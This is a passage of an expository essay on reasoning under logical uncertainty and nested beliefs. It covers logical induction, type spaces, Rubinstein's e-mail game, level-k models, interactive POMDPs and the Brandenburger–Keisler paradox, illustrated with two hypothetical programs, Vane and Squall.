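If Vane has no proof that Squall will cooperate, it needs a credence between 0 and 1 to have some confidence that Squall will. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow such a credence, because Squall's code already determines whether it will cooperate.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an example using a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" can't be true while the claim about the digit is false, so the first claim implies the second, and the rules of probability require the second to be at least as probable. Vane must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

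An agent that met this standard would be logically omniscient, giving every theorem credence 1 at once, however long its proof. No real agent does this, so the problem of logical non-omniscience is to work out what credences an agent should have before it has seen the proofs. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed enforcing the rule about implication only after someone has proved the implication, but that doesn't determine the earlier credences. We could also set every credence to 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears, which gets every theorem right eventually but never predicts a theorem before it is proved.

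### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats credences as prices. Each day a program prints a price from $0 to $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents a credence of 0.30. Meanwhile a theorem prover, called the deductive process, adds theorems to a public list. On day *n* the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

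Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the printed prices. On day *n* a trader can run for a number of steps bounded by some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. In that time it writes a strategy, a rule that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can't make an order jump.

The value of a sentence's shares is unknown while the sentence is undecided, so the definition values a trader's holdings in every world that the list has not ruled out. In such a world, every listed theorem is true and the rules for "and", "or" and "not" hold, but there may be contradictions that the theorem prover has yet to find. A trader exploits the market if its net worth across these worlds has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

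Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked about $10 by then and gains $0.50 a day forever after, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B. Ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the bundle is worth at least $10. Many forecasting methods combine experts' predictions, but each of these traders can contribute without predicting anything, by correcting one kind of inconsistency.

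The floor on losses is essential because, without it, a trader could get unlimited best-case gains from any market by buying or selling more and more shares in a sentence that arithmetic can't decide.

This is a weaker version of the Dutch Book test. The bookie has limited computing time and credit, and the agent fails only if its losses grow without limit.

### What the prices learn

Most proofs of theorems about logical inductors describe a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. If a price kept swinging below $0.40 and above $0.60, for example, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least $0.20 on every swing. So every price converges. Similar trades show that the limiting prices obey the rules of probability and assign probability 1 to every provable sentence.

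The more useful results concern what happens before the limit. Suppose Squall prints "rain", "dry" or "unsure" on every input, but arithmetic can't prove this in general. It can prove each case by running Squall, which might take a century. An efficient program can write down the claim "Squall prints one of the three words on input *n*" for each day *n*, even though it can't check these claims. The price on day *n* of that day's claim must approach $1 as *n* grows, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying cheap shares, waiting for some of the proofs before buying more to limit its risk. The market therefore learns the pattern even though the delay before each claim is proved keeps growing.

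Each day's prices for the three words must also eventually sum to about $1, even if nobody can tell which word Squall will print. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches $0.10 as *n* grows.

The prices of sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute never settle at 0 or 1. Suppose the price of one fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share below $0.50, another below $0.25, another below $0.125, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares, and there would always be worlds in which the sentence is true.

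The consistency of arithmetic is one of these sentences, provided that arithmetic is consistent. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, a logical inductor becomes confident by day *n* that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. But its credence that there is no such proof of any length stays strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor therefore violates the Gaifman condition, as Christiano and colleagues' credences do. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both satisfy that condition and become coherent in the limit.

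### How the algorithm sets the prices

The definition would be of little interest if no program could satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one that does.

1. List every efficient trader. A program can do this by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit, and stopping each one when its time runs out.
2. Run copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy's orders shrink whenever they could lose more than its budget in some remaining world.
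3. Combine the copies into a single trading firm. The copy of trader number *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*), and only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*.
4. Find prices at which the firm's trades on day *n* can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than $1. If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too, because some budget would be large enough to cover its losses. The firm owns a fixed fraction of that copy, and all the other copies together can cost the firm at most $2. The firm's gains would therefore be unlimited, which contradicts step 4.

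Step 4 can be carried out even though the prices and the firm's orders depend on each other. Suppose a rule raises a sentence's price if the firm would buy it and lowers the price if the firm would sell it, keeping the price within the range from 0 to 1. The rule is continuous because the firm's strategy is, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm places no orders, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, neither of which can earn it a profit. The program then searches for fractions close enough to these prices.

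For example, suppose only two traders care about a sentence, and their budgets don't restrict them. The first has a total weight of 1/2 and wants 0.9 − *x* shares when the price is *x*. The second has a weight of 1/4 and wants 0.3 − *x* shares. The firm's order is

½(0.9 − *x*) + ¼(0.3 − *x*) = 0.525 − 0.75*x*,

which is zero at *x* = 0.70. At that price the firm's share of the first trader's order buys 0.1 shares, its share of the second's sells 0.1, and the two cancel. If the second trader's opinions keep turning out wrong, its smaller copies will run out of money and the price will move towards 0.90.

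### Beliefs about today's prices

Arithmetic can describe this algorithm, so the market also has prices for sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price of A is between $0.60 and $0.80". By the introspection theorem, the market learns to price such sentences correctly. The sentence gets a price near $1 if the price of A is inside the interval by more than a small margin, and near $0 if it is outside by more than that margin. Both the margin and the pricing error shrink to zero over time. If the market kept mispricing these sentences, a trader could exploit it by reading the price of A and then trading the sentence about it.

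The theorem covers sequences of sentences, one for each day, that an efficient program can generate. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular sentence on a particular day, because the market may not yet have learned to predict its own prices. Christiano and colleagues' agent, by contrast, is certain of its credences to any finite precision from the start, but no program can compute those credences.

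Introspection seems to bring back the paradoxes. For each day *n*, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day *n* is below $0.80. The table shows what a trader with access to the exact price could make from one share.

| Price on day *n* | Sentence | Best trade | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | True | Buy | $0.30 |
| $0.79 | True | Buy | $0.21 |
| $0.80 | False | Sell | $0.80 |
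| $0.90 | False | Sell | $0.90 |

A market would lose money at any price to a trader that buys below $0.80 and sells otherwise, so no market could meet the definition if the definition allowed this trader. The definition requires continuous strategies, which excludes this trader because its strategy jumps at $0.80. A permitted trader might buy one share at $0.79, reduce its order smoothly to nothing at $0.80, and sell one share at $0.81. The market can avoid losing money to this trader by setting the price at $0.80, where the trader places no order.

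The price can't stay at $0.79, because some other trader with a narrower transition, perhaps from $0.799 to $0.801, would keep buying at that price and make $0.21 a share. Nor can it stay any other fixed distance above or below $0.80. The price on day *n* of that day's sentence therefore converges to $0.80, as the paradox-resistance theorem states. The same argument works for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

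On each day the sentence is still either true or false, depending on which side of $0.80 the price falls. The gap between the price and $0.80 eventually becomes too small for any given trader to use. Suppose the sentence is true on 80% of days. Someone who buys a share at about $0.80 every day gains $0.20 on those days and loses $0.80 on the others, which averages 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.80 = 0. If some efficient method could pick out days on which the sentence was true more than 80% of the time, a trader could profit by buying on those days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, though it needn't settle there.

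This answer is more satisfying than declaring 0.80 to be the right credence, because it explains why nearby credences are unstable. But it relies on limiting what the bettors can see. Campbell-Moore's warning that an agent shouldn't bet according to its credence in such a sentence still applies if the other party can read the credence exactly.

After day *n*, anyone with enough computing time can work out that day's price and see whether the sentence was true, so the sentence's later prices move to 0 or 1.

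### Trusting later prices

A limited reasoner's credences about π may not add up as probabilities should, so the usual derivation of Reflection doesn't cover them. In a logical inductor, trading makes today's credence match the average credence expected later.

A bundle of ordinary shares can serve as a contract that pays whatever the price of A is on some later day. On day 100, the bundle contains a hundredth of a share in each of the sentences "the later price is above 0", "above 0.01", and so on up to "above 0.99". If the later price is $0.62, the first 62 of these are true and the bundle pays $0.62. The market's expectation of the later price is the cost of this bundle.

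Suppose A costs $0.50 today and the bundle costs $0.70. A trader buys A and sells the bundle, which leaves it with $0.20. On the later day it sells A at that day's price, which covers what it owes on the bundle, so it keeps the $0.20, give or take a cent. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so the gaps must shrink to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result "no expected net update", and they prove a more general version, "expected future expectations", for any quantity between 0 and 1 that is definable in arithmetic.

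Matching averages doesn't guarantee trust, as the faulty Vane that chose its Friday credence at random showed. The self-trust theorem adds a condition about the later price. Let *P*ₘ(*φ*) be the price of *φ* on a later day *m*, let *E*ₙ be the market's expectation on day *n*, and let 1(*φ*) be 1 if *φ* is true and 0 if it is false. Let *B* measure how clearly *P*ₘ(*φ*) exceeds a threshold *p*. It is 0 up to *p*, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above *p*, and stays at 1 from there. The theorem is

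*E*ₙ[1(*φ*) × *B*] ≳ *p* × *E*ₙ[*B*],

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as *n* grows". The claim *φ*, the threshold and the later day can all change with *n*, as long as suitably efficient programs can generate them.

If *E*ₙ[*B*] isn't close to zero, we can divide both sides by it to get, roughly, that today's credence in *φ*, given that the later credence will be above *p*, is at least *p*. Suppose Vane's credence in a claim is 0.30 today. Its credence in the claim, given that further reasoning will raise that credence above 0.95, should be at least 0.95. This has the form of Dorst's Trust, with the agent's later credence in place of the right credence.

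The theorem would be false if *B* were replaced by an exact condition. Let *φ* be true exactly when its own price on day *m* is below $0.50. If that price is at least $0.50, *φ* is false, so today's credence in *φ* conditional on such a price should be 0. An exact version of the theorem would require that credence to be at least 0.50.

The blurred condition avoids this. If the threshold is 0.48 and *B* reaches 1 at 0.49, *B* will be 1 whether the later price is slightly too low or slightly too high, because that price will be extremely close to $0.50. Learning that *B* is 1 therefore doesn't reveal whether *φ* is true, and today's credence stays at about 0.50, which is above the threshold. If the threshold is exactly 0.50, *B* is positive only when *φ* is false. But the later price then exceeds $0.50 by so little that *B* and both sides of the inequality are close to zero. The market can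 thus trust its later prices in general and still correct for their errors in the paradoxical cases.

A logical inductor avoids the Löbian obstacle because its credences only have to approach the right values, and it does not have to prove that its later credences will be accurate.

The theorem is about the algorithm's later output, though, which a particular machine might not produce. If a fault corrupts Vane's memory on Thursday night, Friday's printout will differ from the price the theorem covers. Vane would have to learn about faults from evidence, as with anything else in the physical world. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a market could do this if some of its sentences stood for observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, but they leave the details to later work.

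### Guarantees without dates

If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. We could even ruin its prices on any finite number of days, because limited losses don't count as exploitation. We therefore can't use a program's past prices to show that it is not a logical inductor, however unreasonable those prices are or however many days they cover.

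No program can compute, in general, how long we must wait for good prices. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that is outside some margin after the day computed for that margin. The first search succeeds if the sentence is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because its price then converges to something below $1. We would have a method for deciding whether any sentence is a theorem, and no such method exists.

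Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable probabilities therefore applies here too. Logical inductors have an advantage over other methods that converge, because they learn patterns well before the proofs are found. But the theorems don't specify when this learning happens either.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it searches by brute force for each day's prices. With only 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and checking each one can mean valuing the firm's trades in 2⁵⁰ worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues intended the algorithm as an ideal that practical methods might imitate. They suggested trying a version with a limited subject, simple traders and approximate prices, and said that how well it would perform was an open empirical question.

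Besides being slow, the algorithm updates in a way that is not very transparent, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. When an agent conditionalises, we can identify the evidence that changed a credence. Here, a price changes because the combined orders of many traders have changed, which may not correspond to any reason we would recognise. We also can't make the algorithm concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so it can't help Vane decide which calculation is worth running.

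The strongest argument for the criterion is how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed the criterion to secure two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed, including calibration, introspection and self-trust. This is good evidence that resistance to efficient traders captures something important about reasoning, but weaker evidence about how an agent with a week to think should reason, because most of the ten hold only in the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accordingly treats logical induction as a model to refine in developing a theory of bounded rationality that could predict the results of some machine learning experiments without anyone running them.

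### From credences to choices

An agent with excellent credences still needs a way to choose. The obvious method is to estimate what would happen if it took each available action and pick the best. But if Vane is a deterministic program that will keep the floodgate shut, "Vane opens the floodgate" is logically false, and asking what would follow from it is like asking what would follow if 7 were even.

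People are quite good at reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical claim were false, even when it is true. In 1993 a mathematician could have explained what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, including the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. After the theorem was proved in 1994, any statement at all could be derived in standard logic from the assumption that it was false. A logical inductor might give sensible answers to such questions before it finds a proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this.

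The credence in flooding given that the gate opens is the price of "the gate opens and the town floods" divided by the price of "the gate opens". Suppose Vane almost never opens the gate, so the second price is $0.001. If the first price is $0.0001, the conditional credence is 0.1, and if it is $0.0009, the credence is 0.9. These first prices differ by less than a tenth of a cent, so traders gain almost nothing by correcting an error, but the difference could determine what Vane should do. Early in learning, the ratio may even exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with prices of $0.12 and $0.01, a ratio of 12, and they cap such values at 1.

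*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) starts from choices instead of logical sentences. Its agents face a sequence of decision problems, which may include bets on digits of π and games against other agents. It replaces traders with efficiently computable hypotheses, which recommend choices and promise rewards for following them. Roughly, a rational agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promised high rewards are borne out. The agent therefore tests a hypothesis about opening the floodgate by acting on it, and no longer depends on a ratio of two tiny prices.

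These tests could become very rare. An agent that tested a hypothesis on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would run only 20 tests in the first million days. But each test means following advice that may be bad, and making tests rare doesn't help if a single mistake can't be undone. The approach therefore suits repeated bets on digits much better than operating a floodgate above a town.

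## Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

A logical inductor can treat Squall as another program whose output it has to predict. But if Squall also tries to predict Vane, its output depends on what it believes about Vane, including what it believes about Vane's beliefs. Vane then needs a credence in rain, credences about Squall's credence in rain, credences about what Squall thinks Vane's credence is, and so on. Game theorists call this infinite list a belief hierarchy, and for years they had no convenient way to work with one.

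### Types

In 1967, John Harsanyi introduced type spaces to model agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. A type space has a set of states of nature, which describe the facts that don't concern anyone's beliefs, and a set of types for each agent. Each type assigns a probability to every combination of a state of nature and the other agents' types.

Suppose Saturday will be either rainy or dry. Each program is either a "wet" type, whose instruments point to rain, or a "fine" type, whose instruments don't. The numbers in this example are invented.

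| | Rain, other is wet | Rain, other is fine | Dry, other is wet | Dry, other is fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wet Vane** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Fine Vane** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Wet Squall** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Fine Squall** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

We can work out wet Vane's hierarchy one order at a time.

1. Its credence in rain is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.
2. It gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to wet Squall, whose credence in rain is 0.8, and 0.3 to fine Squall, whose credence is 0.2. So it is 0.7 confident that Squall's credence in rain is 0.8.
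3. Wet Squall is 0.7 confident that it faces wet Vane, and fine Squall is 0.3 confident of this. So wet Vane is 0.7 confident that Squall is 0.7 confident that Vane's credence in rain is 0.6. It gives the other 0.3 to Squall being only 0.3 confident of this.

An agent's credence can differ from what it expects another agent to think that credence is. For example, Wet Vane's credence in rain is 0.6, but on average it expects Squall to estimate that credence at 0.39.

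A type is defined as a set of beliefs about types, but this circularity is harmless because sixteen numbers determine all four types' beliefs at every order. The same numbers determine how Vane should learn from Squall. If wet Vane found out that Squall's credence in rain was 0.8, its own credence would rise to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Type spaces usually make each agent certain of its own type, so they leave out the doubts about one's own credences that earlier sections covered. This assumption is mostly a convention. Heifetz and Samet (1998) remark in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* that dropping it would change only a few lines of their paper.

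### A space that contains every type

The table has no row for a Squall that thinks Vane ignores its barometer. We could add one, but any table might still omit the type that matters. Heifetz and Samet define a universal type space as one into which every other type space (with the same states of nature and agents) fits in exactly one way, with all its beliefs preserved. An analyst with such a space could use any small table without worrying that the framework itself had excluded something.

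The obvious candidate is the set of all coherent hierarchies, in which the higher orders agree with the lower ones. For example, if Vane has credence 0.6 in rain, Vane must give a total of 0.6 to the combinations that include rain. Vane must also be certain that Squall's beliefs are coherent, certain that Squall is certain that Vane's are, and so on. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) calls this condition common certainty of coherency.

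A hierarchy is a list of beliefs, but to calculate expected values, Vane needs a single probability function over the weather and Squall's entire hierarchy. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that if the states of nature form a compact space, as any finite set does, every coherent hierarchy extends to exactly one such function. The hierarchies can therefore serve as types, and together they form a universal type space. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel extended this in 1993 to complete separable metric spaces, such as the real line. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) constructs a similar space for large populations, in which agents have beliefs about how opinions are distributed across everyone else.

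In models of knowledge, as the first section explained, a vast number of different information cells can fit all of the players' formulas. But with probabilities, under these conditions, the hierarchy determines the rest uniquely, so the analyst doesn't have to add an assumption about how Squall's types map to beliefs.

*Data as Commodity* (2025) calls the universal space the correct general answer but "useless for computation", because second-order beliefs already require probabilities over a continuum of possible credences, third-order beliefs require probabilities over those probabilities, and so on.

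Mertens and Zamir's result also depends on the topology of the space, which describes which states are close together. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, show that the result can fail without a topology. Their example uses an infinite sequence of sets of numbers, each contained in the one before. The sets are so scattered that someone can coherently be certain that a hidden number is in the first *n* sets, however large *n* is. But nobody can coherently be certain that it is in all of them, because no number is. Heifetz and Samet encode this in an agent's beliefs about another agent, using more of the sets at each order. Every order agrees with the orders below it, but no type in any type space has the whole hierarchy.

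A universal space still exists in this setting. Heifetz and Samet (1998) build it from only the hierarchies that occur in some type space, which may not include every coherent one.

Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, argues that every hierarchy does correspond to a type. He proposes a version of the extension theorem that doesn't need topology, and objects that Heifetz and Samet's counterexample treats products of the same sets in different orders as identical. This objection seems weak, since reordering the sets in a product only relabels its coordinates. He also tests a simplified example that uses a different set at each order of belief, whereas the original uses the same states of nature throughout. Heifetz and Samet's conclusion therefore appears to stand.

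None of this affects a finite table, where the hierarchies are always well defined, as *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025) notes. In that paper's infinite example, a player has a credence about the state of nature but none about whether the other player considers that state possible, because the model assigns no probability to that event. We can't solve this by giving every set a probability. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (2006) proves that if every set has to count as an event, there is no universal space, even when probabilities only need to add up over finitely many events.

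For many purposes, we might not need the whole hierarchy of beliefs. *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) describes types by the actions that survive successive rounds of strategic reasoning, and proves that any finite sequence of these descriptions occurs in some finite type space. If high orders of belief had little effect on what agents do, we could use a small type space and ignore the higher orders.

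### The e-mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that high-order beliefs can matter a great deal. In a slightly simplified version of his game, two programs, Vane and Squall, each control a floodgate on the same river. Waiting always scores 0. In a flood, a program that opens its gate scores 1 if the other opens too and −2 if it doesn't. On an ordinary day, opening scores −2.

Floods happen on 20% of days, and only Vane can see the river. If there is a flood, Vane's computer sends Squall a message. Squall's computer automatically confirms it, Vane's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost. When the first message arrives, Squall knows that there is a flood. When its confirmation arrives, Vane knows that Squall knows, and each further delivery adds another order of knowledge.

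It might seem that both programs should open once enough messages have arrived. But neither ever should.

1. On an ordinary day, Vane waits.
2. Suppose Squall has received nothing. Either it is an ordinary day, which has probability 0.8, or there is a flood and the first message was lost, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A flood is therefore only about 2% likely, so Squall waits.
3. Suppose Vane has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either that message was lost, with probability 0.1, or Squall's confirmation was, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first is more likely, at 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and in that case Squall waits, by step 2. Opening would score at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.59, so Vane waits.
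4. Suppose Squall has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, its confirmation was probably the message that got lost. If so, Vane is in the position described in step 3 and waits, so Squall waits too.

The argument repeats for any number of messages. More reliable equipment doesn't help, because an agent whose last message went unanswered always thinks it more than 50% likely that this message, rather than the reply, was lost. If only one message in a million fails, the computers exchange about a million messages in a typical flood, and both programs still wait. If the flood were common knowledge, both could safely open, since neither would gain by waiting if it expected the other to open.

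No finite number of orders of knowledge is a safe approximation to common knowledge, since even a million can lead to different behaviour. Common knowledge can instead be approximated using probabilities. Suppose a siren sounds during floods, and each program hears it independently with probability 0.99. A program that hears it and opens can expect to score 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 if the other follows the same rule. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) called this condition common *p*-belief, which means that everyone gives the flood a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. The siren creates common *p*-belief with *p* = 0.99, but the e-mails never create it for any *p* of one half or more.

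Rubinstein found his result paradoxical, because it is hard to believe that people would keep waiting after dozens of confirmations. The result holds only if both programs follow the argument through every step and expect each other to do so. If Vane suspected that Squall would stop reasoning after ten steps and open, Vane should sometimes open too. A more general result is fragile in the same way. In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that, in a broad class of games, common belief in rationality allows nearly every type only one action, provided that everyone reasons to infinite depth and this is commonly believed. Heifetz and Kets (2013), in *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, show that this no longer holds once players may suspect each other of reasoning only to a finite depth.

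### Models that stop at a finite depth

In a well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44 makes sense, and so on. Each step requires one more order of belief in the other players' rationality, and common knowledge of rationality leaves 0 as the only rational guess.

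Level-*k* models assume that players reason only a few steps about each other's beliefs. In one game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, so its guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37 and clustered around 33 and 22. The target was therefore about 24, so a level-2 player would have come close and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

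In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, each player assumes that the others are a mixture of all the levels below its own. If a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, it expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, about 27.

These models predict how people first play a game better than equilibrium does, but partly because the modeller chooses what level 0 does and how many players are at each level. A player's level may not be a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found no correlation between people's estimated levels in two families of games. A level that Vane inferred from one game might therefore be of little use for predicting play in the next.

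Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, extend the same idea to agents that act repeatedly and learn. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem for an agent that can't see the state of its environment. The agent has credences over the possible states, updates them after each action and observation, and chooses actions by expected reward. In the interactive version, each possible state includes the physical situation and a model of the other agent's credences, goals and abilities.

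The beliefs are nested much as in level-*k* reasoning. A level-0 agent has credences only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has credences about both the physical state and level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has credences about level-1 models, and so on.

To update, Vane has to work out what each model of Squall would have done, what Squall would then have observed, and how that would have changed Squall's credences. Let *s* be the physical state, *m* a model of Squall, *a* Squall's action and *o* Vane's observation, with primes for the next step. Leaving out Vane's own action, on which the later terms can also depend, the new credence is

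*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × P(*a* | *m*) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × P(*m*′ | *m*, *a*, *s*′),

where the sum covers every earlier state, model and action. The last term is the probability that Squall makes an observation that turns model *m* into model *m*′.

Suppose both programs start with credence 0.5 that the river is rising, and each takes a private reading that is right 80% of the time. Vane's reading indicates that the river is rising. If it is, Squall's credence is now probably 0.8, and if it isn't, probably 0.2.

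| | Squall's credence is 0.8 | Squall's credence is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rising** | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| **Not rising** | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

Vane knows that Squall opens its gate only when its credence is above 0.75. If Vane sees the gate open, only the first column remains, and Vane's credence that the river is rising goes up from 0.8 to 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. If the gate stays shut, Vane's credence falls to 0.5. Squall's behaviour gives Vane a second source of evidence about the river, but only because Vane has a model of what Squall believes.

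The calculation grows quickly in two ways. With two possible readings at each step, the number of credences Squall might have can double at every step and exceed a million after 20. Vane also has to solve the planning problem of every model it considers. If it considers ten models of Squall, each of those includes ten models of Vane, and each of those includes ten simpler models of Squall, Vane has to solve 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 planning problems before its own.

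A more basic objection is that a level-*k* agent always places itself above everyone else. If Vane and Squall are both at level 2, each thinks the other is at level 1 or lower, and both are wrong. In the guessing game, a room full of level-2 players would all guess 22 when the target was 15. More evidence can't fix this within the level-*k* model, because Vane gives the correct model of Squall zero credence, and conditionalisation never raises a credence from zero. If Vane moved up to level 3, it could model Squall correctly, but it still couldn't model another level-3 agent. The next section covers whether two learning agents can have priors that include each other.

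A level-2 Vane will still predict Squall well whenever Squall behaves like one of the simpler models, whatever Squall's real level. But Vane can't tell from the model when this is so, and would have to check its forecasts against what Squall does.

### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

A type space has no top level, because both agents' types can describe each other at every order. Its weakness is that it can leave out some beliefs. As Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) explain, game theorists who want to derive players' strategies from their rationality often assume a type structure that contains all possible beliefs. Otherwise an action might look irrational only because the model lacks a type with the belief that would justify it.

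Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, asked whether such a model can exist. They used possibilities instead of probabilities. In each of its states, Vane considers some of Squall's states possible, and Squall does the same for Vane's. Vane *believes* a claim about Squall if the claim is true in every state that Vane considers possible. Vane *assumes* the claim if Vane also considers possible every state in which the claim is true. An assumption is therefore an agent's strongest belief, the one that implies all its others. If the states Vane considers possible are exactly those in which Squall expects rain, Vane assumes that Squall expects rain. It also believes, but doesn't assume, that Squall expects rain or snow.

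The paradox, with Vane and Squall in place of the original Ann and Bob, is that the following can't be true:

*Vane believes that Squall assumes that Vane believes that Squall's assumption is wrong.*

Let D be the property that a state of Vane's has if every Squall state it leaves open rules out that same state of Vane's. In a state with D, Vane believes that Squall has ruled out the state Vane is actually in. Suppose that Vane, in some state *v*, believes that Squall assumes D. Then every Squall state that *v* leaves open must leave open exactly those of Vane's states that have D.

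- If *v* has D, take any Squall state that *v* leaves open. It leaves open every state with D, so it leaves *v* open. But *v* has D, so the same Squall state must rule *v* out.
- If *v* lacks D, it leaves open some Squall state that leaves *v* open. That Squall state leaves open only states with D, so *v* has D after all.

Both cases are contradictory, so no state of Vane's fits the description.

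A counting argument shows that some assumptions must be missing. If Squall has three states, there are seven non-empty sets of them, so Vane needs at least seven states, one for assuming each set. Those seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so Squall needs at least 127 states, not three. But this argument applies only if the agents must be able to assume every set of states, including sets that nobody could describe. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem relies on a much weaker requirement, covering only sets that a statement in the model's own first-order language can define, using "and", "or", "not", "every", "some" and the two agents' possibility relations. Even so, every model has a hole, meaning a statement about one agent that is true in some state but that the other agent can't assume.

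The theorem also narrows down where the hole must be. In every model, there is one at or within at least one of these statements:

- a statement that is true in every state of one of the agents;
- Squall rules nothing out;
- Vane believes that Squall rules nothing out;
- Squall believes that Vane believes this;
- Vane has D;
- Squall assumes that Vane has D.

If there is no hole at the first four statements, we can show that some state of Vane's has D. If Squall can assume D, the last statement is true in some state. But the argument above shows that Vane can't even believe it.

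The paradox arises only if we use the strong notion of assumption and require each agent to be able to assume anything about the other. If we require only that each agent have some state in which it *believes* each possible statement about the other, we can easily build a model. For each Squall state, we give Vane a state in which it is certain that Squall is in that state, and we do the same for Squall. We can also easily build a model in which Vane can assume anything about Squall if we don't require the same of Squall.

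The theorem is also consistent with Mertens and Zamir's result. Their universal space contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee that every definable statement can be somebody's strongest belief. The counting argument already rules out most assumptions for a real program with finite memory, so the theorem matters more to theorists whose proofs need a model with nothing missing. Brandenburger and Keisler describe the result as a limit on giving the players the analyst's own tools, since the players can think about some statements that they can't assume.

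### Other versions of the paradox

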